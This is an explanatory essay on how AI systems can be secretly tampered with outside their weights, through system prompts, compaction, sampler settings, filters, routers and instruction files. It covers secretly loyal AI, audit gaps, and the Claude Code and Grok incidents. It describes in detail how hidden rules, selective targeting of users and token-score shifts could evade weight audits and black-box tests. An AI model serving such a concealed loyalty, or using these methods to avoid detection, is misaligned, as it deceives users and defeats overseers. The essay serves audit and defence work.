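# Tampering with an AI system outside its weights: scaffolding, retrieval, tools and serving infrastructure

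## What happens between a request and an answer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which text is likely to come next. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, and fix those numbers once training ends. People use the model as part of a larger system, such as a chat assistant or an AI agent (a system that takes actions, such as editing files or placing orders, as well as answering). The system also contains a lot of ordinary software and data, which determine what the model reads and what happens to its output. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters and an architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

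The serving stack is all the software and data, other than the weights, that a deployed system uses to turn a request into an answer or action. The same weights can behave quite differently in different stacks. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, over obscene material. The court blamed the application rather than the underlying model, because components of the application had elicited the behaviour. Someone who wants an AI system to serve them secretly can likewise change its behaviour by altering the serving stack and leaving the weights alone.

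### One request, step by step

Suppose a clerk at a hospital asks an agent to find the cheapest supplier of surgical gloves and place an order. The request first reaches the scaffold, the program around the model that builds its input, keeps its memory and runs it in a loop. Many engineers call this a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, treats the two words as near-synonyms. The smallest scaffold in the sample has about 100 lines of code, while production ones reach a million.

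The scaffold assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. The clerk's sentence is a small part of it. The system prompt comes before that sentence and contains standing instructions that the operator writes and the user usually never sees. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a scaffold that builds its system prompt from six pieces: an identity for the agent, memory from earlier sessions, guidance on each tool, facts about the environment, behavioural rules, and skills for particular kinds of work.

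Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, builds a prompt. The program on the user's computer supplies the instructions and the list of tools, and the server adds its own system message and arranges everything into the final prompt. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. A user who reads all the code on their own machine therefore still doesn't see the server's system message, which has the highest priority.

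Next the scaffold may search the hospital's price lists. Retrieval means searching a document collection and placing the best matches in the context. Many systems search by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a passage is about, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. The index of embeddings is one more thing that somebody can alter. Barbaste and colleagues found no embedding search over code in any of the eleven coding agents, which rely instead on plain text search, file-name patterns and instruction files that the scaffold finds by itself.

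The context must also describe the tools, which are outside programs that the model can ask the scaffold to run, such as a web search or an order form. Each description gives the tool's name, its arguments and a plain-language explanation. The descriptions, the model's tool calls and the results form the tool layer, and third parties write much of it. Eight of the eleven coding agents support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models. According to Bolin, an MCP server can change the list of tools it offers during a conversation.

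The scaffold then sends the context to the company that runs the model, either directly or through a gateway, a service that forwards requests and answers. In Codex, a line in a settings file sets the destination, which can be any server that implements the same interface. At the other end, a router selects the model or server that handles the request. Scaffolds can also contain routers. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) includes rules that assign different subtasks to different models in its list of a harness's parts.

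The server cuts the context into tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. The model passes them through its weights to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A separate piece of code, the sampler, picks one of these tokens. The server adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats from the model's computation until the output is complete.

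The sampler's settings can change how likely each answer is, even when the weights and context stay the same. For example, a model might give three supplier names (each a single token, for simplicity) probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the temperature, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The probabilities stay the same at T = 1, but at T = 0.5 they become 78%, 20% and 2%.

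An output filter may then block, edit or replace what the model produced. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats request handling as a chain of transformations from the user to the output, with filtering at the end by ordinary program rules or a second language model. Other code at this stage only reformats the output. The agents in *SIA* (2026), for instance, contain a routine that converts the model's response into the answer format a test requires.

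The model outputs either an answer or a tool call. The clerk's agent will probably begin with a call, such as a search of suppliers' prices. The scaffold runs the search, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in a single turn, which may exhaust the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. Scaffolds deal with this by compaction, which replaces the conversation so far with a shorter version. In the set-up that *SWE-Milestone* (2026) tested, Anthropic's Claude Code compacted at about 160,000 of 200,000 tokens and Codex CLI at about 245,000 of 272,000. The model then works from the shorter version, which in Codex includes an encrypted item that the user cannot read.

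### The same path as a formula

The walk-through fits on one line:

y = g(s(f_W(c(x))))

The formula reads from the inside out. The request is x, and c builds the context from it. The model f, with weights W, turns the context into probabilities. The router selects W. The sampler s picks tokens, g stands for everything that happens to them afterwards, and y is the resulting answer or tool call. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses a shorter version, in which the model is a learned function from context to output. Splitting off s and g is useful because someone can alter either of them separately.

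The line simplifies in two places. Model and sampler take turns, so that the n-th token is really

t_n = s(f_W(c(x), t_1, ..., t_(n−1)))

and g receives the whole sequence, or pieces of it where the system shows text as it comes. An agent also goes round more than once. If o_k is the result of the tool call in round k, the next round starts from x_(k+1) = (x_k, y_k, o_k). One false price in an early search result thus stays in the context of every later round, at least until compaction.

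Replacing c with an altered version c′ can change the output even though W stays identical, and the same is true of altering s or g. A router altered to send the request to other weights, W′, also leaves the original weight file unchanged. A weight audit (an examination of the weights by checksum, behavioural test or inspection of the model's internals) covers only W.

A few components fall under more than one letter. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a malicious adapter, a small set of extra trained numbers that the server loads on top of the base weights, can change behaviour without modifying them. An auditor who hashes only the base file will miss it. The tokenizer, the code that cuts text into tokens, is another such component, since altering it can change how the system splits dangerous strings. Someone can also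 alter the program that carries out f's arithmetic.

### Integrity, hashes and signatures

The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplies most of the vocabulary for checking such parts. Under its definition of *integrity*, data has integrity if nobody has altered it without authorization since it was created, transmitted or stored. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems, including the infrastructure that runs the model as well as the weights, the training data and the training infrastructure, but its threat analysis focuses heavily on poisoned training data.

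A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. NIST's *hash function* entry compares this string to a fingerprint, because it depends on the entire contents of the file and finding two different files with the same hash is computationally infeasible. Banerjee and Aarne recommend using such hashes to guard against model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate one with it.

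A digital signature links the fingerprint to a signer. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, the signer uses a private key to sign the data, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. This establishes who vouched for a file and that the file has not changed since, but not that it was harmless when signed.

Some parts of the serving stack are easier to hash in advance than others. *SIA* defines the scaffold as the fixed, non-weight part of an agent, and a fixed file has one hash. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) objects, in effect, that scaffolds do not stay fixed, because they reassemble or extend their prompts and tool lists as they run. The program file may therefore match its published hash even when the context it builds contains a sentence nobody approved.

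### Secret loyalties, bugs and policies

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Their summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused this intentionally. The principal could be a state, a corporation or an executive at an AI company. (Lawyers use the word almost the other way round, for the person an agent openly works for, which in the glove example would be the clerk or the hospital.)

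The definition refers to models, but a disposition of the whole system can meet every condition in it. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, an essay on threat vectors, lists inserting loyalty clauses into system prompts as a way to create a secret loyalty, alongside methods that work through training. Kwon and colleagues sort loyalties by how widely they activate and how freely the model chooses its actions, and tampering with the serving stack can produce loyalties across the whole range. A filter rule that swaps one supplier's name for another is narrow on both counts, while a hidden sentence in the system prompt asking the model to look after that supplier's interests is broad on both, because the model decides when and how to do so.

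Many changes to a serving stack are innocent. NIST's *tampering* entry requires an act to be both intentional and unauthorized, so a bug does not qualify. For example, Bolin reports that early MCP support in Codex listed the tools in an inconsistent order, which kept the server from reusing earlier computation. The bug altered the context, but nobody intended it to. A disclosed policy is also innocent. OpenAI keeps Codex's instructions for each model in a public code repository, where anyone can read and criticize them.

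NIST's second condition is hard to apply when the operator makes the change, because an operator can authorize anything in its own system. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a platform company that secretly instructs its shopping agent to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. A human agent may not secretly profit from acting for someone else, but an AI agent apparently can. For secret loyalties, disclosure is a better test than authorization. A change fails that test if someone made it deliberately to serve a particular interest and concealed it from the people it affects. Many operators keep their system prompts confidential for ordinary reasons, and a hidden instruction to be brief betrays nobody, unlike one to pick the more expensive gloves.

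Intent is hard to establish from outside. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of its own origins. If so, the behavior was not a secret loyalty as Kwon and colleagues define it, but users would have seen the same answers either way.

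### Who can reach which part

Banerjee and Aarne list the likely attackers by identity and motive: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organizations. Grouping attackers by access is more useful for deciding what to check, since a state that recruits an employee has only that employee's access.

| Actor | Position | Parts within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Has no permission to change the system | c, through documents, web pages and tool results that the system reads |
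| Supplier | Delivers a component or service | Whatever it delivers: tools and skills in c, adapters and inference code around f, s or g, or a whole gateway |
| Insider | Works for the operator or the model's provider | Any part their permissions cover, including the router |
| Operator | Runs the service and sets its rules | Every part it runs itself |

Outsiders can reach the least of the system, but they are the largest group, since anyone can publish a web page. They also try to gain more access. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) lists credential theft among the attacks on serving infrastructure, and a thief with an engineer's password has practically the same access as an insider.

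The supplier's share has been growing. Nine of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied load skills, which are instruction packages in a common file format. Marketplaces for skills and plug-ins have also appeared. The *Lifecycle* survey lists tool manifests, browser extensions and agent skills as routes for supply-chain attacks, and mentions prompt templates hidden inside software packages.

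Insiders start with legitimate access and know where the monitoring has gaps. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. A misaligned AI agent also counts as an insider if its operator has given it permission to change the serving stack.

How much of the system an operator can change depends on what it rents. A company that builds the hospital's purchasing agent on someone else's model controls most of c and its own part of g, but it can change f_W and s, which the model's provider operates, only through the settings the provider offers. *Inference-Layer Security* argues that the serving side is far easier to defend than the weights, because the platform has full visibility of it and well-tested controls over it. A dishonest platform would have the same visibility and controls, and it would usually hold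 the signing keys as well.

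## What a weight audit checks and what it leaves out

The three kinds of weight audit (checksum, behavioural test and inspection of internals) detect different problems. Even if a model passes all three, its developer has shown less about the product than a buyer might think, because the product includes more than the weights.

### What a pass establishes

To verify a checksum, the auditor compares the weight file's hash with a reference hash, which the developer normally recorded when it approved the model. A match means that nobody has edited or swapped the file since then. But the file will also match if someone trained a loyalty into the model before the developer recorded the hash. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend signing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, and verifying them at each stage. During training, there is no stable hash to check against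 because every update changes the weights.

In a behavioural test, the auditor sends the model prompts and looks for suspicious patterns in its answers. This works well for crude, constant biases. Banerjee and Aarne note that an evaluator can uncover a general slant towards one government by asking about politically sensitive subjects many times, but they expect such tests to miss backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A small sample can also miss suspicious answers that are rare. If an auditor collects n independent answers and none is suspicious, the true rate of suspicious answers to such prompts could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For thirty answers, that is almost 10%.

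Inspection of internals means studying the weights and the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Banerjee and Aarne report that this can often find backdoors that behavioural tests miss, although it takes more skill and, for models with hundreds of billions of weights or more, a lot of computing. A pass means the auditor's tools found none of the internal patterns they can detect. Loyalty may be hard to detect this way, because any model that has read a lot about a company will have internal patterns for it, and the inspector has to tell favouritism from ordinary knowledge.

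### Scope: the audit tests one part of the system

All of these methods examine f_W in the formula y = g(s(f_W(c(x)))), but the hospital clerk only sees the output of the whole composition. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026), a conceptual paper by a consultant in São Paulo, lists eight ingredients of a deployed system's behaviour. Only three of them (the base weights and two kinds of later training) end up in the weight file. The other five are hidden instructions, retrieved text, changes to the model's internal activations during the computation, changes to individual token scores, and sampler settings.

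Changes to activations are a particular problem for inspectors. Several published methods steer a model by adding numbers to its internal state while it runs, without changing the weights. An inspector who studies the weight file on a separate machine won't find such an addition, because it exists only in the code on the production server.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) similarly argues that testing a model on a benchmark gives a limited view of the wider system, whose failures may come from how developers put its parts together. *Secretly Loyal AIs* recommends that alignment audits cover the whole system, and names retrieval, tools, memory and the router as parts that an attacker could compromise. Its author admits not knowing how attacks on most of these parts would work in practice.

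### Binding: the audited file and the served file

An auditor normally receives a copy of the weights or access to a test server. The audit does not verify that the production servers load the same weights. The operator could serve different weights from the start, or an insider could swap them later.

Banerjee and Aarne propose periodic checks that the served model still matches the reference hash, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They also want several people to authorize each deployment, with an independent check that the deployed model is an approved checkpoint. Operators often convert weights to a more compact number format before serving them, which changes the hash, so the auditor also needs a reference hash for each approved conversion.

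An audit also needs to be tied to the rest of the stack. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a record that links the approved version to a specific deployment, including when and where it went live and which version of the surrounding application called it. The record would also include prompt policies, decoding settings, the configuration of retrieval and tools, and any safety layers. Camargo adds that the date matters because an operator can change these settings while the model's name stays the same. A finding such as "Model X showed bias B" is therefore incomplete without the configuration and the date. Such a record depends on the honesty of whoever writes it, so Camargo and others turn to remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what a machine has loaded.

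### Selectivity: tampering that only some users meet

A loyalty in the weights can respond only to what is in the context. The serving stack can also use information it never shows the model, such as the user's account number, location and payment history. Operators have good reasons to treat users differently, such as releasing a new version to small groups first or to one country at a time. *Audit Trails* recommends that they record these releases so that a reviewer can tell whether a disputed answer came from a limited pilot. Someone can use the same mechanisms to target tampering at chosen customers. Camargo models this as a steering strength that varies by user, high for people the system rates as receptive and low for those likely to resist. He presents it as technically feasible and does not claim that any major provider does it.

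Kwon and colleagues describe secret loyalty along two dimensions, how widely it activates and how freely the model chooses its actions. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats loyalties that are broad on at least one of these dimensions as the most worrying.

A tester will run into a loyalty sooner if it activates broadly, but will find it harder to recognize if it acts broadly, because no two instances need look alike. A serving stack can easily combine narrow activation with broad action. A rule in ordinary code determines when the loyalty applies, and a hidden sentence in the context lets the model decide how to act on it. Training the same combination into weights takes more work, because the model has to learn both the condition and the behaviour.

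### A system that passes all three audits

Suppose 2,000 hospitals use the purchasing agent, and an employee of the company running it has a secret arrangement with a glove supplier, C. The employee adds a rule to the scaffold. When one of 40 chosen hospitals sends a request about gloves, the scaffold inserts a one-sentence instruction to prefer C into the model's context.

An outside auditor has already examined the weights and confirmed that their hash matched the reference. In test purchases on the auditor's own machine, the model chose suppliers A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, which was reasonable given their prices. The auditor also inspected the model's internals and found no special treatment of C. These findings remain correct after the employee adds the rule, because the weights have not changed. At the 40 hospitals, however, the agent now chooses A, B and C 30%, 10% and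 60% of the time.

If the hospitals send similar numbers of requests and 5% of requests concern gloves, the rule affects 40/2,000 × 5% = 0.1% of the traffic. An auditor who tests the live system from a new account will never trigger the rule, however many requests they send, because the account is not on the list. An auditor with access to real accounts could still miss the rule, because a random sample of 1,000 requests from all the traffic has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) of containing no affected request. A single affected request would probably go unnoticed, since the untampered system also recommends C 10% of the time.

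But suppose an auditor already suspects C and tests glove orders from one of the 40 hospitals. In twenty requests, the tampered system would recommend C about twelve times, compared with two for an untampered system.

### Testing the deployed system from outside

The obvious fallback is to test the live system, which closes much of the scope and binding gaps because the tester interacts with whatever the operator actually serves. But the glove example suggests that the test's success depends on what the tester already knows. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how much that knowledge matters.

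Researchers trained a narrow secret loyalty into the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit one particular politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to go ahead about 70% of the time. They rarely did so when the user expressed no such views or when the politician was a different one, and in ordinary conversations their output was almost the same as that of the original models.

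Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of prior knowledge. At each level they used five static techniques, meaning fixed sets of handwritten prompts. For example, they asked the model directly about its loyalties, wrote the opening of its answer or private reasoning for it, used it without the usual chat format, and let it write the user's turns as well as its own.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection by static techniques |
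|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus what activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus who the principal is | 0–17%, depending on technique and model |
| 5 | Both the principal and what activates the loyalty | 18% for the true principal, 4–8% for four other politicians |

Knowing the principal helped a little, but knowing only the activating condition did not. Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, did no better at the first three levels. At level 5 it elicited the loyal behaviour in 40–50% of its audits of the trained models. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits, so even these results need to be compared with results for other principals.

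The samples were small, with 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level, and 20 conversations for each Petri audit. By the 3/n rule, a zero in the table is compatible with a real rate of several per cent. The failure was also partly due to the loyalty, which did not activate reliably in conversations unlike those in its training. Lamerton and Roger did not test methods that inspect a model's internals, but they point to earlier work in which simple classifiers detected other backdoors from a model's internal state.

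Monitoring the training data gave better results. Lamerton and Roger built data sets in which 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the examples were poisoned, and had another language model rate 100 random examples from each for how worrying they looked. Of the examples with the highest rating, 5 out of 7, 3 out of 5 and 1 out of 3 respectively were poisoned. These numbers are tiny, and the monitor probably gave its top rating to only about half of the poisoned examples it saw, or fewer. But finding one poisoned example is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker could create poisoned data that looks harmless.

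### How much of this carries over to the stack

The loyalty in this experiment was in the weights, so anything it shows about the serving stack is an inference. Camargo supplies an argument for part of that inference. Let P(w) be the probability that the audited model gives to token w in some context, and Q(w) the probability that someone would like it to have. Q may be any distribution that gives no probability to tokens that P rules out. A model computes a score for each token, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. If the serving code adds log(Q(w)/P(w)) to each score, the new probability is

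P(w) × exp(log(Q(w)/P(w))) = Q(w)

In the glove example, with each supplier's name as a single token, this means multiplying 60%, 30% and 10% by 1/2, 1/3 and 6, which gives 30%, 10% and 60%. A different model could produce Q from its own weights, with untampered serving code. Nobody could tell the two systems apart from their answers.

If a tampered stack gave the same answers as one of Lamerton and Roger's models, any test based on answers alone would therefore do equally badly on both. Even if such a test found a bias, it could not show whether the bias came from the weights or from elsewhere in the stack. Camargo notes that access to token probabilities, response times or a trusted copy of the model can narrow the search, and statistical tests of remote models build on this.

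Testing the stack differs from auditing weights in other ways. Direct questions sometimes expose a hidden system prompt, since the model has the text in its context and may repeat it. But techniques that write the start of the model's answer or bypass the chat format need access that many products don't offer. Monitoring the training data, the method that worked best, has no direct counterpart, because changing a filter rule requires no training. The nearest equivalent is reviewing every change to code, prompts and settings, which outsiders usually cannot do.

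In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) offer more encouraging evidence. Two of their three experiments altered parts of the stack. One used 100 versions of a Mistral model with different system prompts, half of which told the model to prefer natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice. The other used 120 retrieval systems, some with access to restricted finance or personnel documents. In both, they sent every system the same questions, converted the answers to embeddings, and measured how far apart the systems' answers were. A classifier trained on 80 labelled systems then sorted the rest. With well-chosen questions, it did better than chance on the system prompts, and it made almost no errors on the retrieval systems after about ten questions.

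In the simplest case, let ρ be the probability that a randomly chosen question reveals nothing about the difference between the two classes. The chance that m questions all reveal nothing is ρ^m. With ρ = 0.7, ten questions bring it below 3%. The full bound adds a term that shrinks only as the number of labelled systems grows, so extra questions cannot make up for too few examples. An auditor therefore needs a collection of systems known to have the bias in question, which in practice requires a good idea of who the principal is. If the tampering doesn't affect the auditor's account, every question sent from that account is uninformative, so ρ = 1 and ρ^m stays at 1 however many questions the auditor asks.

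An auditor who doesn't know the principal can work through a list of candidates. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* regards the existence of a specific principal as something defenders can use. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, mostly senior officials and AI company leaders, and 500 to 2,000 more if technical insiders are counted. Lamerton and Roger would test each candidate with each plausible activating condition, running perhaps 20 automated audits per pair. With 25 candidates and 20 conditions, that is 10,000 audits. However, the list is designed for attempts to seize power, so it would not help an auditor find a model that favours a particular glove supplier. For commercial favouritism, every company in every market would be a candidate.

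The same essay suggests having models from different laboratories check each other's work, since a single principal is unlikely to have compromised all of them. This works less well when the tampering is in the stack. A hospital that reaches three laboratories' models through one compromised gateway, or gives all three the same altered price list, may get the same wrong answer from all three.

### A loyalty in the stack compared with one in the weights

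A loyalty in the weights has to survive any training that follows. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that the attacker would probably also have to train the model to resist later correction, because companies keep updating frontier models after release. A loyalty that survives may spread to new models. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes secretly loyal systems that build the next generation and make it loyal to the same person. A filter rule or hidden sentence does not reproduce itself, but it can outlast the model it was written for, because it also applies to any new model the operator installs behind the same scaffold. It lasts until somebody overwrites the component, which can happen by accident. *Secretly Loyal AIs* mentions that colleagues might edit the attacker's prompt, and that the attack takes more work where a company uses many specialized prompts.

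An insider can redirect a rule in the stack to another customer, weaken it or remove it before an inspection, perhaps within minutes, whereas changing a loyalty in the weights requires more training and another deployment. But a capable model with a trained loyalty can find opportunities that nobody wrote a rule for.

Tampering with the weights and tampering with the stack also leave different traces. Poisoned training data may survive in storage, and the altered weight file remains available for study. Tampering with the stack leaves edit histories, access logs and sometimes text that a user can extract. According to Camargo's comparison of steering methods, users may be able to extract hidden prompts and retrieved documents, but changes to activations or token scores add no text to the context. If the insider restores the old configuration and the company keeps no reliable logs, investigators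 may have little to examine.

Tampering with the stack around a model requires fewer people to cooperate than tampering with its weights. Someone who has trained a disloyal model must still get the company to deploy it, and *Secretly Loyal AIs* suggests the easiest way would be to win colleagues over by giving the model an attractive new capability. One person with edit permission may be able to add a rule to the scaffold, unless the company requires a second person to approve changes. The essay rates a plain-text loyalty clause in a developer's base system prompt as implausible because too many colleagues could read it. That argument is weaker for a small operator, or for a supplier's component that nobody reviews.

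Anyone who copies a model's weights, whether by stealing them or by downloading an open model, also copies any loyalty in them, but not a loyalty in the operator's stack. A customer who can run the same weights elsewhere can therefore check whether the favouritism persists under the same visible instructions and settings. If it disappears, the operator's stack is the likely cause.

### Is poisoned training data the main danger?

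Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the primary route for attacks on the integrity of AI systems, and give other routes lower priority because they are easier to detect. Their examples concern the weights. Weights set to zero are visible, and adding random noise makes the model perform worse than saved checkpoints. They are more worried about model swaps, and consider checksums the most promising defence against them.

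This reasoning depends on having a trusted version to compare with. The fixed parts of the stack, such as the system prompt template, filter rules and sampler code, are files, so a checksum would expose an unauthorized edit to them as readily as a swapped model. Retrieved documents, tool results and an agent's memory are harder to check because they change legitimately all the time and so have no single correct hash. Checksums also fail against a dishonest operator, who usually holds the signing keys. A defender can't count on a drop in performance to reveal tampering either, because an agent that favours one glove supplier may be as capable as before at everything else.

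Banerjee and Aarne's choice of likely attackers also depends on how hard it is to alter a model. They leave out financially motivated criminals because they judge the gains too small to justify the technical effort. Tampering with the stack can take as little as editing one rule, so money becomes a much more plausible motive. Their ranking seems right for the gravest case, a capable model that pursues someone's interests wherever it runs and passes the loyalty on. For ordinary favouritism by a vendor or an employee, the stack looks like the easier route.

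An attacker can also tamper with both the weights and the system prompt. Banerjee and Aarne mention in a footnote that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor in the model. Someone reading the prompt would see an odd phrase at most, and someone testing the weights without that phrase would see normal behaviour. To set off the backdoor, a tester would have to run the model with the prompt, as the operator serves it.

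## Scaffolding: system prompts, instruction files, memory and context management

The system prompt is only one of the texts that a scaffold puts in front of the model. For an agent in the middle of a long job, the function c in the formula works roughly like this:

c(x) = fit_L(P, F, M, H, x)

P is the system prompt, F the instruction files that the scaffold finds in a project, M the notes it has saved from earlier sessions, H the conversation so far with its tool results, and x the new request. The function fit_L orders these texts, gives each a role, and shortens the result to fit within L tokens. The model's input also includes tool descriptions, which an attacker can also poison. The scaffold also sends settings such as the reasoning effort, which influences how long the model reasons before it answers.

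### How a change to each part alters the answer

A model cannot check where a sentence came from. It has only the role label and the surrounding text, and the scaffold supplies both. For example, a supplier's web page might describe C as the hospital's preferred supplier. A well-trained model should treat that sentence as advertising when it arrives in a tool result, but will probably treat it as hospital policy if an altered scaffold copies it into the system prompt. Changing the order of two conflicting instructions of equal rank may also change how the model resolves the conflict.

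Anyone who can read the context can see an added sentence, but not a missing one. Suppose the agent has collected ten quotes for gloves, the lowest at $4.10, $4.30 and $4.60 a box, and the $4.60 quote is from supplier C. When the context fills up, an altered compaction routine leaves the two cheapest quotes out of the shorter version, and the agent recommends C as the cheapest offer. Its reasoning is sound given the quotes it has, and a reviewer who reads that context will find no hidden instruction or bad argument. Omission can also remove a rule. If the hospital's instructions include asking a person before paying more than last year's price, an agent that never receives that line will pay the higher price without asking.

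The reasoning effort setting affects a model's answer without changing the text the model reads. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Claude Code's scaffold picks a default level and sends it to the model's interface as a parameter. Someone could lower the level for chosen customers. An agent that reasons less is more likely to overlook a delivery charge in the small print, so this would help any supplier that hides its costs there rather than favouring C directly.

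### Three mistakes in Claude Code

Anthropic published that post on 23 April 2026, after about a month of complaints that Claude Code had got worse. Its engineers traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Anthropic made the changes to save time or shorten answers, not to serve anyone's hidden interest, so they were errors rather than tampering, but they are still good evidence of what a scaffold can do. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, the changes did not affect the weights or the API, through which other companies' software reaches the same models.

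| Change | In effect (2026) | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent answers |
| Deletion of the model's earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| A length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

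Anthropic lowered the default effort because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In its own tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. The company announced the change in the product and later added notices about the setting, but most users kept the new default even though they could change it.

The second change is a real case of omission. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning only once, when a user returned after more than an hour, to make resuming the session cheaper. A bug made the program keep deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task was deleted. The model kept working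 with less and less record of what it was trying to do, although nobody had put anything false into the context.

The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, the engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction in the 20 April release.

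A drop of 3% is easy to miss. If it means that the success rate falls from 60% to 57%, a tester needs about 4,200 tasks per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that the old and new prompts are tested on separate random tasks. Running both on the same tasks reduces the number, but a tester with a few hundred tasks can still easily miss the drop.

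Besides the problem of sample size, many employees used a different build from the public. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. It passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and the engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Because each change affected different users at different times, the complaints together looked like a vague general decline. Someone hiding a change could create the same conditions on purpose, for example by exempting employees' accounts from it.

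Users could check for changes themselves because Claude Code leaves session files on their machines. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's published audit of 6,852 of these files, containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun to change code more often without studying it first, and that it reasoned less deeply. Anthropic's post doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she reports fit the causes it gives. Laurenzo could measure a decline without seeing the system prompt or the server because she had records from before and after it.

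### The changes to Grok's prompt

A change to Grok's system prompt in May 2025 comes much closer to tampering. For a few hours on 14 May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated topics, such as a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorized modification to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The modification "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to xAI. The company said the change broke its internal policies, and it reversed the change.

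xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but the person responsible got round it, according to the statement that Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes. The company did not identify that person. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it was also silent about what happened to the staff involved. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an earlier incident in February as well.

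Going by xAI's own account, the immediate cause is fairly clear. Outsiders cannot tell, however, whether the edit was an attempt to advance somebody's interests, a personal protest or something else. It was clumsy enough that users noticed within hours, because Grok brought up South Africa when they asked about baseball. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa would have produced far fewer strange answers and might have lasted much longer.

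The reason Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's views two months later is harder to establish. If the model was acting on knowledge of its own origins, as xAI said, the behaviour came from the weights together with a search tool, and nobody needed to write an instruction to consult him. This explanation is plausible, but xAI had a strong reason to prefer it. A tester could check it by removing lines from the prompt one at a time, as Anthropic did, starting with any that identify the model as xAI's product. If the searches stopped, this would support xAI's account. If they continued, the cause could be in the weights or in a part of the stack that the tester hadn't changed.

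### Instruction files

Coding agents also take instructions from files in the project they are working on. A file called AGENTS.md, for example, might explain how a team names its variables and runs its tests. The agent is designed to follow these files, but any program that can write to the project folder can write one.

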